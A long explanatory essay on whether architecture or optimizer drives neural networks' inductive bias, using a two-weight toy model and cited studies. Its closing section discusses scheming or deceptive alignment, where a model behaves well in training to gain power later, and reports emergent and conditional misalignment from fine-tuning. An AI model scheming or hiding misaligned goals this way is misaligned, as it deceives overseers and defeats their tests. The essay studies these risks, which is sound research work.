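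Large steps can also prevent a network from fitting its data exactly. Marion and Wu describe a 2025 study of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The weights that minimize the training loss make the model reproduce its training images, but this minimum is very sharp, so a large enough learning rate keeps gradient descent from settling there. The optimizer changes the learned function by keeping the training loss above its minimum, rather than by selecting among equally good fits.

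Minibatch noise isn't essential for good generalization. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) trained modern image networks on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. They matched SGD's test accuracy by tuning the training procedure and adding explicit regularization. Because they needed the extra regularization to match SGD, noise may still affect generalization in ordinary training.

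### Equal fit and different functions

To show that an optimizer changes which solution training finds, an experiment should compare networks that fit the training data equally well. Otherwise, one network may do better only because its training has progressed further.

Muon's advantage on rare classes is partly an effect of this kind. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues studied spectral descent on data where some classes have many more examples than others in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. Gradient descent learns the dominant components of the data first, while spectral descent learns all of them at the same rate.

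Suppose a common class supplies 90% of the examples and a rare class 10%, and each class has one weight to learn, with a target value of 1. Under squared error, gradient flow gives these weights at time t:

1 − e^(−0.9t) for the common class, and

1 − e^(−0.1t) for the rare class.

Under gradient descent, when the common weight has reached 90% of its target, the rare one has reached only 23%. Spectral descent moves both weights at the same speed, so they reach their targets together. If training continues, gradient descent also reaches both targets, and the learned functions are the same. In the simplified setting that Vasudeva and colleagues analyze, the methods likewise converge to the same solution, but spectral descent does much better on the worst class early in training. This helps if training stops early, as it often does, but it could hurt if the weaker components are noise or misleading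 shortcuts that gradient descent would not yet have learned.

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Ashia Wilson and colleagues, 2017) gives a constructed example in which different optimizers fit the training data perfectly but learn different functions. Each input has one feature equal to its label, −1 or 1, and two features that always equal 1. Each positive input also has one feature that appears in no other input, and each negative input has five such features. Slightly more than half of the training examples are positive.

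With squared error, full-batch training from zero and no stability constant, Adam gives every active feature a weight of the same size. The output on a training example is exactly its label if the weights are 1/4 for the first three features and for the unique features of positive examples, and −1/4 for those of negative examples. A new input has unique features that the model has never seen, so they add nothing, and the output is

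(y + 2)/4

Adam's output is 0.75 for a new positive example and 0.25 for a new negative one, so it classifies every new example as positive. Its error rate is close to 50% if the classes are nearly balanced. Gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution, which relies mostly on the first feature. With six positive and four negative training examples, its outputs are 0.93 for a new positive example and −0.58 for a new negative one, so it makes no errors.

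The same study found that Adam and other adaptive methods generalized worse than SGD in several practical networks, often despite equal or better performance on the training data. This ranking has not held up in general. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) tuned more of each method's settings, including Adam's ε, and found that adaptive methods never did worse than SGD with momentum. Adam closely approximates SGD with momentum when ε is large and the step size is rescaled, so enough tuning should let Adam match its performance. Tuning can therefore remove the difference in accuracy by changing Adam's bias, but Adam and SGD may still learn different functions at their usual settings.

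Adam's bias is sometimes better than gradient descent's. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) studied small ReLU networks on data made of Gaussian clusters. Gradient descent learned a straight decision boundary, while Adam used more varied features and learned a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. Adam-trained networks also did better on several datasets where a simple cue was misleading. The study's proofs use the average gradient over the data distribution, so they don't compare two networks that fit the same finite training set.

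In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) pretrained language models on simplified datasets until the loss was close to its minimum. Models with the same pretraining loss could still perform differently when adapted to other tasks, depending on the training algorithm, the size of the model and how long training continued after the loss had stopped improving. The models that transferred better tended to lie in flatter regions of the loss. The pretraining loss alone therefore doesn't determine which internal features a model has learned.

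The choice of optimizer also led to smaller differences among the MNIST networks of Mingard and colleagues, all of which had perfect training accuracy.

### SGD can also find bad solutions

Whether SGD finds a solution that generalizes well can depend on where training starts. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020) showed this in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* by training standard image networks on random labels, then switching to the correct ones. Without explicit regularization, SGD fitted the correct labels perfectly but generalized poorly, which is evidence against a strong bias in SGD itself toward good solutions. With regularization, starting from the random-label weights did not hurt final generalization.

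The two-weight example behaves the same way. If gradient descent starts at (20, −10), it ends at (21, −8), which fits the training example but predicts 50 for the input (2, −1). A small amount of weight decay eventually brings the weights close to (1, 2). For linear classification, Soudry and colleagues proved that the effect of a bad start fades even without weight decay, but only logarithmically. Neural networks have no such general guarantee, because their loss can have many separate minima.

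This experiment runs the same optimizer from two starting points, ordinary random weights and weights already trained on random labels. It shows that SGD's usual success depends partly on starting from ordinary random weights. The architecture position can explain this, because such weights usually lie in the large regions of weight space that correspond to simple functions, whereas training on random labels moves the network somewhere that random initialization would almost never reach. The experiment also counts against the pure architecture position in one respect, because the posterior depends only on the final data and the prior, while SGD's result also depends on the path it takes.

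### Choosing an optimizer for its bias

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Razvan Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose and design optimizers partly for the kind of solution they produce, even when this slows training. They distinguish between the functions an architecture can express and the smaller set that training can reach. For example, recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, but training may not reach some of the necessary weights because the gradient almost vanishes along the way.

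One test of this idea used Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changes to different weights interact, whereas Adam rescales each weight separately. A small network learned three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. The network trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy across the three tasks at the end, so it forgot less of the earlier tasks. Its internal activations also had a lower effective rank than those of networks trained with SGD or AdamW from the same starting weights. In a second experiment, the network learned two digit classes at a time. The network trained with Adam ended with high accuracy only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

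In the first experiment, each optimizer was tuned separately, and training on each task was stopped according to test error. This is a sensible way to compare methods in practice, but it doesn't match training loss, so some of the difference in rank or forgetting could come from how far each network had trained. The paper describes its examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

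Their second example is an optimizer that favors sparse weights. It multiplies each gradient entry by |w_i|^β, so weights near zero hardly move. In the two-weight example, training with β = 1 and very small steps from (0.0001, 0.0001) ends at about (0.016, 2.49). The difference-of-squares model ended at the same point from α = 0.01, so changing the optimizer has the same effect here as changing the parameterization.

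Pascanu and colleagues discuss an objection that follows from this equivalence: if a parameterization can produce the same bias, there may be no need to build it into the optimizer. They accept the premise, but argue that one form can be easier or more efficient to use than the other. For example, someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model usually can't redesign its architecture but can still choose how to update its weights.

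## Can the two biases be cleanly separated?

The difference between ordinary training and guess and check is well defined once we choose a network, a way of writing its function in terms of weights, and a distribution for the starting weights. But the last two choices don't clearly belong to either the architecture or the optimizer, and even changing the units in which we measure a weight can change the result.

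### The choice of coordinates

In the two-weight example, suppose we write w2 as b/2 and train w1 and b. Fitting the training example then requires w1 + b = 5. Gradient descent from zero raises w1 and b equally and stops at 2.5 each, which is (2.5, 1.25) in the original weights. The prediction for the input (2, −1) changes from 0 to 3.75. If we draw w1 and b from a standard Gaussian, the solutions from guess and check are also centred on (2.5, 1.25) instead of (1, 2).

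*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) traces such changes to assumptions that people usually leave unstated. Gradient descent needs a metric, which defines the length of a step, and a probability density needs a measure of volume. If we convert both along with the weights, the results of both methods stay the same. In the example, the converted metric makes b move four times as fast as w1, and the converted prior gives b a standard deviation of 2. Standard software doesn't convert the metric, so it takes a plain gradient step in whatever coordinates the programmer chose.

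Volumes can change even more when the conversion isn't linear. If w = b³, the values of w between 0 and 0.001 fill 0.1% of the interval from 0 to 1, but the corresponding values of b fill 10%. A claim that good solutions fill most of the weight space therefore depends on the coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues used the curvature around a trained network's solution to estimate the probability of the training data under the prior. They then rewrote the network with weight normalization, which stores the length and direction of a weight vector separately. Without the proper conversion, the estimate fell by a factor of more than a million, although the network still computed the same function.

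The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the network's predictions, and is commonly used to reduce the optimizer's dependence on the coordinates chosen for the weights. But *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) shows that when a model has more weights than it needs, the natural gradient's direction in weight space still depends on those coordinates, because many different weight changes have the same effect on the function.

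### Five things to vary

A more useful division has at least five factors: the function class, the parameterization, the starting distribution, the update rule and the stopping rule. Each row of the table changes one of them in the two-weight example. The first row is gradient descent on w1 and w2, starting at zero and stopping when the example fits exactly.

| Factor | Change | Solution | Prediction for (2, −1) |
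|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Function class | w1 and w2 must be equal | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Parameterization | w2 = b/2, with b trained | (2.5, 1.25) | 3.75 |
| Starting distribution | Start at (2, 0) | (2.6, 1.2) | 4 |
| Update rule | Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the output reaches 4 | (0.8, 1.6) | 0 |

Restricting the function class and changing the update rule give the same solution here, so we can't tell from the learned function alone which of the two produced it. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) tunes the non-linear functions inside transformers to particular tasks, and similarly notes that one could change the inductive bias through the initialization or the optimizer instead.

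One label can also cover several factors. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that the "standard" and "neural tangent kernel" parametrizations of wide networks differ in architecture, learning rate and prior, although researchers speak of them as if they were two ways of writing the same model.

### Why a fully connected network ignores locality

Images have local structure, since nearby pixels tend to belong to the same object. Convolutional networks use this structure and usually do much better on images than fully connected ones. Yet a wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, if some of its weights are zero and others are equal. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, attribute the performance gap to a symmetry of the network and its training procedure together.

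Treat an image as a list x of pixel values, and let U be a rotation in the space of such lists. (This isn't the same as turning the picture. It can shuffle the pixels or blend them all together.) The first layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W. If we replace every image x with Ux and start from WUᵀ instead of W, the first layer's output is unchanged:

WUᵀ · Ux = Wx

All later layers therefore receive the same signals. The gradient for W has the form δ·xᵀ, where δ is the error signal that reaches the first layer. On the rotated data it becomes

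δ·(Ux)ᵀ = (δ·xᵀ)·Uᵀ

so after one step the new weights are still the original network's weights times Uᵀ. The same is true after every later step. If the entries of W start as independent Gaussians with equal variance, W and WUᵀ are equally likely starting points. Training on rotated images therefore gives the same distribution of predictions for rotated test images as ordinary training gives for ordinary ones. The network has no built-in reason to prefer patterns in neighboring pixels over patterns in any other combination of pixels.

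This symmetry can make learning much slower. Suppose each input has d entries, all zero except one, which is −1 or 1 and equals the label. A learner with this symmetry can use only the labels and the inner products between inputs. If it is trained on fewer than d/2 examples, a new input is perpendicular to all of them at least half the time. In those cases it can only guess the label, so its overall error rate is at least 25%. A model that applies one shared weight to every position needs only one example.

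The main theorem covers a harder task, in which the inputs are 2d independent Gaussian numbers and the label depends on whether the first d or the last d have the larger sum of squares. Any learner with the rotation symmetry needs a number of examples proportional to d². Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so the learner does equally well on every rotated version of the task. Telling these versions apart takes on the order of d² bits, and each label supplies at most one. A two-layer convolutional network can add up the squares in each half, which leaves only a few numbers to learn, so the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with d.

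For a related regression task, the bound has no unknown constants. The target is a weighted sum of the squares of d inputs. To bring the squared error below a fraction ε of the target's average square, a learner with the symmetry needs at least

d(d + 3)/2 · (1 − ε) − 1

examples, while a convolutional network needs at most d. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 4,634 examples compared with 100.

The theorem holds for every learning rate schedule, with or without momentum and weight decay. It also applies to guess and check with Gaussian weights, because rotating the inputs leaves the prior unchanged. Gradient descent and the posterior could therefore agree perfectly in a fully connected network and still both need far more data than a convolutional network does.

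### Changing the optimizer breaks the symmetry

A trained network has a symmetry only if the update rule, the starting weights and any penalty on the weights all respect it. Li and colleagues list combinations that meet this condition in fully connected networks.

| Change to the inputs | Update rule | Starting weights of the first layer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent, same distribution | Any power of the weights' sizes |
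| Rotation | SGD with momentum | Independent Gaussian, same variance | Squared weights |
| Any invertible linear change | Newton's method | All zero | None |

Sign descent, the simplified version of Adam, breaks the rotation symmetry. Rotating the two-weight example can turn the training input (1, 2) into (√5, 0) and the new input (2, −1) into (0, −√5). Gradient descent predicts 0 for the new input before and after the rotation. Sign descent predicts 1.67 before the rotation and 0 after it, because the second weight then has a gradient of zero and never changes.

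Adam therefore treats individual pixels differently from blends of pixels, but it has no information about which pixels are neighbors. Li and colleagues tested this limit with a ring of d pixels, two of which are white. The task is to tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any learner that treats all orderings of the pixels alike needs at least d/10 examples to reach 25% error. A convolutional network needs about nine examples to solve the task with 99% confidence, regardless of d.

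A network without built-in locality can learn it from data. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, trained a fully connected network with β-LASSO, which adds two operations to each step of SGD. It moves every weight a small, fixed distance towards zero, then sets any weight whose magnitude is below a threshold to zero. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks with one wide image-processing layer followed by two fully connected layers. A locally connected layer processes small patches, as a convolutional layer does, but uses separate weights for each patch.

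| First layer | Update rule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SGD | 78.63% |
| Fully connected | β-LASSO | 85.19% |
| Locally connected | SGD | 85.86% |
| Convolutional | SGD | 87.05% |

The new update closed about nine tenths of the gap between the fully connected and locally connected networks. With SGD, the first layer's filters were dense, although nearby pixels had similar weights. With β-LASSO, each filter used a sparse set of pixels in one small area of the image. Nothing in the update refers to pixel positions, so this locality came from the images. Some knowledge of images entered in other ways, since Neyshabur used data augmentation and applied a stronger penalty to the layer that corresponds to the convolution.

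The data can matter even without a special update rule. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) reports that fully connected networks learn local, repeated filters when the inputs have local structure that correlations between pairs of pixels don't capture.

### Turning a convolutional network into a fully connected one

A fully connected network can also get a preference for locality from its starting weights. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and saved copies during training. They rewrote each copy as a fully connected network that computed the same function, with zeros for the missing connections and repeated values for the shared weights. They then trained these networks for another 100 epochs with all the weights free to change.

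Even a copy made before any training reached about 62.5% test accuracy, compared with 57.5% for a fully connected network that started from ordinary random weights. Copies made after about 20 epochs did better than the original convolutional network, which reached about 72%. The extra connections learned rough silhouettes of objects, which were useless alone but improved accuracy when combined with the local filters.

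The converted networks also stayed close to their convolutional form. d'Ascoli and colleagues divided the norm of the weights outside the local patches by the norm of all the weights. This ratio never exceeded 8% in the converted networks but was about 97% in the ordinary fully connected one.

The two kinds of fully connected network had the same function class and update rule, so the advantage came from the starting weights. One could credit this to the architecture, because the weights came from a convolutional network, or to the training procedure, because they are only a starting point. If the convolutional network was trained before its weights were copied, the result also includes the effect of that training. Copying the weights before any training avoids this, but they still differ from ordinary starting weights in sparsity, repetition and scale all at once.

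### Comparing whole training paths

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared many more combinations. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, optimizer, batch size, weight decay, augmentation and random start. Different architectures have different weight spaces, so they compared the networks' predictions instead. If p_n(c) and q_n(c) are the probabilities that two networks assign to class c for image n, the distance between the networks is

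−(1/N) · Σ_n log Σ_c √( p_n(c) · q_n(c) )

This is zero when all the predictions match. They compared whole training paths by pairing points at which two networks had made equal progress towards the correct labels.

The training paths differed most by architecture, then by optimizer and batch size. Fully connected and attention-based networks followed different paths from convolutional ones. The effect of the optimizer depended on the architecture. Convolutional networks trained with Adam formed a separate group from those trained with SGD, but networks with other architectures did not separate this way. Differences between architectures were larger on test images.

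All the paths also lay close to a low-dimensional surface. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this similarity to the task, so it doesn't favor either the architecture or the optimizer as the source of the bias.

The measure can miss differences that matter for generalization. Suppose two networks agree on 99% of images, and on the rest one gives 99% probability to the right class while the other gives 99% to a wrong class. Their distance is only about 0.016, less than the typical 0.05 between a network and the average over random starts, yet the test error could rise from 1% to 2%. Matching networks by progress also removes differences in training speed. Networks that first learned random labels soon rejoined the usual path on the training images but ended with a higher test error.

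The selection of networks matters too. Mao and colleagues began with 3,120 configurations and excluded those that failed to train properly, although the optimizer can cause such failures. In a smaller ImageNet experiment, they trained the residual networks with SGD and the attention-based network with a variant of Adam, so architecture and optimizer changed together.

The ranking also depends on which options a study includes. Mao and colleagues compared very different architectures but only three optimizers: SGD, SGD with Nesterov momentum, and Adam. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) made smaller architectural changes to language models, such as changing the position encoding, and compared AdamW with Muon and its relatives. Changing the optimizer often affected the models' internal signals more than the architectural changes did. Jha and Reagen measured how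 many directions these signals effectively use in each feed-forward layer. For rare words, doubling the layer's width multiplied this number by about 1.4 with AdamW and 2.0 with Muon. Such differences remained even between models with the same loss.

### What a fair comparison needs

When researchers compare optimizers, they should use the same network, parameterization, data, augmentation and distribution of starting weights. They should also tune each optimizer equally well, repeat each run from several starts, and compare networks at the same training loss. Comparing architectures is harder, because two networks of different shapes can't share starting weights. Converting one network into the other's architecture can make both start from the same function, but even then d'Ascoli and colleagues found it unclear which learning rate would be fair for networks of such different sizes.

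The experiment should also include every combination of the options. Suppose the true weights in the two-weight example are (2.5, 1.25), so the right answer for (2, −1) is 3.75. The table shows the size of the prediction error, counting the change from w2 to b/2 as a change of architecture.

| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| w2 trained directly | 3.75 | 2.08 |
| w2 = b/2, with b trained | 0 | 0 |

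Changing both factors lowers the error from 3.75 to 0. If we change the architecture first, it accounts for the whole improvement. If we change the optimizer first, the error falls to 2.08, so the architecture accounts for only the remaining 56%. The two answers differ because of the interaction, which is the effect of the optimizer in the first row minus its effect in the second:

(3.75 − 2.08) − (0 − 0) = 1.67

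Both orders give the same percentage only when this is zero. Averaging the two orders attributes 78% to the architecture, but averaging is a convention, and the figure changes to 65% if we measure squared error instead.

Real networks have large interactions too, even between two parts of the architecture. In Neyshabur's experiments with SGD, replacing the single wide image-processing layer with eight smaller ones raised the accuracy of convolutional networks by 2.7 percentage points but lowered that of fully connected ones by 15. The average effect of depth, a loss of about 6 points, matches neither result. In some of Jha and Reagen's experiments, when they moved some of a model's normalization steps to after each layer, AdamW failed but optimizers like Muon still reached a useful loss.

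## Does the answer help predict what an AI system has learned?

A test set can usually show how well a classifier has learned its task, but AI safety researchers worry that testing might not be enough for a capable AI system. Such a system could acquire a goal its developers didn't intend, understand how they train and test it, and behave well only because that helps it gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this scheming. Evan Hubinger, in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls it deceptive alignment and points out that such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one during training. Predicting which one will come out of training is therefore a question about inductive bias.

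The two-weight example shows this problem on a small scale. Every solution on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5 outputs 10 for the input (2, 4), and tests on other multiples of (1, 2) can't distinguish the solutions either. Their outputs differ on inputs such as (2, −1). If it isn't safe to try those inputs, developers have to predict the output from what they know about training.

### Counting the ways to behave well

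Hubinger compares three kinds of model that would do equally well in training. One has the developers' goal built in. Another tries to find out what the developers want and do it. A schemer has some other long-term goal, and behaves well so that it can pursue that goal later. Few goals would work for the first two kinds of model, but a schemer could care about paperclips, stamps or almost anything else. The general form of the argument, given in the May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety*, is that if a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

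Carlsmith explains that the most natural reading of this argument assumes training is equally likely to select each individual model that does well. This premise assigns probabilities to models without reference to the path of training. Carlsmith is wary of it because training may favor one kind of model. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other suitable goal, and each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of candidates. An advantage for non-schemers equivalent to 100 extra steps would then cancel the schemers' greater numbers, and 100 steps is a very small part of a large training run.

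Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument more convincing, in which the variety of suitable goals is a reason to take scheming seriously, but their number isn't used to calculate its probability. Carlsmith estimates the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and has had standard training on varied, long tasks.

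### The same argument predicts overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalize. One of their examples is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so roughly 10^430,000,000 functions fit the training data. Almost all of these functions fail on new problems, yet trained networks generalize.

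Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favor one, because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They also doubt that a network has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill with almost anything. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and a goal is only a way of describing the resulting behavior. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

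In the discussion of the essay, Hubinger replied that the overfitting argument is wrong to count functions. A straight line through the training points is only one function among a huge number, but many different programs compute it, because a short program leaves the remaining bits free, as in the bit-program illustration of Buzaglo and colleagues. Counting programs or weight settings instead therefore leads to the prediction that networks generalize.

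This reply answers the comparison with overfitting, but it doesn't establish that schemers are likely, because that depends on both the number of goals and how much of the weight space each one takes up. Suppose again that there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each scheming goal has 2^(−90) times the volume of a non-scheming one, schemers are about a thousand times as likely as non-schemers. At 2^(−110) times the volume, they are about a thousand times less likely.

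Nobody knows the real figure. Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, and said that researchers don't yet understand the weight space well enough to count weights instead. Belrose answered that weighting models by the distribution of starting weights would no longer be a counting argument, since it doesn't rely on the principle of indifference. They disagree about whether to call this a counting argument, but both would replace a count of functions with a measure over weights.

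For now, each side relies on general properties of networks. Hubinger argues that all three kinds of model need similar knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how much information is needed to specify their goals. A schemer's goal can be very simple, while the intended goal may be complicated. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay considers this the same as the counting argument, because a program that takes its goal from whatever bits happen to be in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness.

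However, a schemer has to keep working out how to behave, which takes extra computation. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Belrose and Pope add that a schemer must change its behavior abruptly in response to subtle cues, whereas networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually with the input. But Teney and colleagues showed that this tendency depends on the network's design, and their experiments didn't involve anything like a goal.

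### Arguments about the path of training

Hubinger makes another argument that doesn't rely on a prior over weights. It applies if training has high path dependence, meaning that similar runs can produce very different models depending on what each model learns during training. With low path dependence, similar runs reach essentially the same simple solution.

The argument starts with a model that has learned a rough substitute for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent trained on a game where the coin was always at the right edge of the screen learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. As a more capable model improves, it also learns about the training process. Correcting its substitute goal takes many small changes with diminishing benefits. Hubinger argues that extending the goal into the long term is a simpler change, and that it immediately gives the model a reason to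 do whatever training rewards. Gradient descent would then extend the substitute goal instead of correcting it.

Carlsmith asks why a schemer should be the easiest model for training to reach, since training could instead produce a model that simply pursues reward. Gradient descent might also be unable to produce a schemer through small changes that each improve performance. According to another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem in the coin experiment.

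The term "path dependence" also covers several questions that Carlsmith prefers to separate: whether a different random start changes the result, whether different training settings change it, and whether a procedure that could jump straight to a finished model would find something that gradual training doesn't. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized differently after fine-tuning on the same data. The evidence for low path dependence includes the match Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and posterior sampling. Carlsmith points out that these findings are compatible.

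In the two-weight example, gradient descent runs from a Gaussian start differ but sample the posterior exactly, while runs from zero all agree but don't sample it. Agreement between runs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for Bayesian sampling.

### If SGD samples the posterior, and if it doesn't

Scherlis and Belrose's split between volume and optimizer also separates these arguments. Counting arguments, when they count weight settings, are about how much volume schemers occupy in weight space compared with other models that do equally well in training. Arguments about the path of training are about whether the optimizer finds schemers more or less often than you would expect from their volume.

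If SGD sampled the posterior exactly, only volume would matter, not the order in which a model acquired its goals and its knowledge of training. Hubinger's argument about the path would then fail, though schemers could still be likely because they might have the larger volume. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* proposes a weaker hypothesis, in which training reaches each low-loss region with probability proportional to its volume but doesn't sample accurately within it. Hubinger's argument would also fail under this hypothesis if schemers and non-schemers occupied separate regions.

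An approximate match between SGD and the posterior might not be good enough. On MNIST, their probabilities for a given function were typically within a factor of ten of each other. If the posterior probability of a schemer were 1%, SGD's probability of producing one could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

If SGD differs substantially from the posterior, developers may be able to make scheming less likely by changing the optimizer, the starting weights or the order of training, but they could also accidentally make it more likely. Carlsmith guesses that the training path matters and thinks this makes scheming more likely, because a model could acquire a scheming goal early and keep it even if training would otherwise favor non-schemers. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers deceptive alignment the default outcome either way.

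### From small classifiers to language models

The direct comparisons between SGD and the posterior mostly involve small classification tasks, often with only two classes. The predictions about scheming concern large language models, which developers pretrain on a huge amount of text and then train further on conversations, human preferences and tasks. No one has compared SGD with the posterior for a model of this kind.

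Training in stages also introduces a difference that those comparisons don't test. The result of gradient descent can depend on the order of the data, while the posterior doesn't. If we train the two-weight model from zero on its usual example, then only on a second example with input (1, 0) and target 3, it ends at (3, 2), which no longer fits the first example, and predicts 4 for (2, −1). In the opposite order, it ends at (3.4, 0.8) and predicts 6. Only (3, 1) fits both examples, so the posterior predicts 5 in either order.

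Recent experiments have tested how training choices affect language models' behavior. Many of them study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is a useful test of inductive bias because a model could fit the same examples by behaving badly only in that narrow area.

The random seed seems to affect the amount of harmful behavior more than whether it appears. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data with different seeds. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case. Harmfulness scores varied most for a Llama model with about a billion weights, where they ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

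*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. This suggests that the seed matters less in large models, but agreement was weaker on infrequent tokens. Average similarity could therefore hide differences in rare behavior, which might include scheming.

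Evidence of this kind is limited partly because gathering it takes a lot of compute. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that few researchers fine-tune large models with several seeds, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) uses small image networks so that it can vary many settings at once.

Changing the learning rate schedule made little difference in one study of emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules. They found no model that fit the training data as well as another and behaved clearly better on unrelated questions. This is some evidence against strong path dependence, but it covers one model and one dataset, and every run started from the same pretrained weights. Those weights also matter,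 since the model's internal signals before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards on two larger sets of questions.

The training method can have a larger effect. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin (2026) found that a student model picked up more misalignment from a teacher model through on-policy distillation, in which it learns from the teacher's assessment of the student's own outputs, than through supervised fine-tuning. But the two methods also give the student different information, so the update rule may not be the cause.

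Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that fine-tuning with Muon after pretraining with Adam led to worse performance. They also found evidence that the switch disrupted what the model had learned in pretraining. They measured performance rather than goals or harmful behavior, but their results suggest that an optimizer's effect can depend on the one used before it.

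Earlier stages of training can also have lasting effects on behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how pretraining texts discussed AI, then trained all the models further on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models that had seen more positive discussion of AI remained better aligned. This doesn't show that the order of training matters, because the models saw different data overall, and a posterior conditioned on all the data could differ in the same way.

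*Conditional misalignment* (2026) comes closer to the problem that worries safety researchers. It trained misaligned versions of GPT-4o further on helpful, honest and harmless conversations. More of this training reduced the misalignment seen in standard tests, but with a system prompt about coding, misaligned answers persisted even after the most training. Standard tests would have missed this, although the model need not have hidden a goal on purpose.

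Apparent effects of training order can also have mundane causes. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in answer length in the training data. After the researchers removed that difference, further fine-tuning could again switch the models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behavior.
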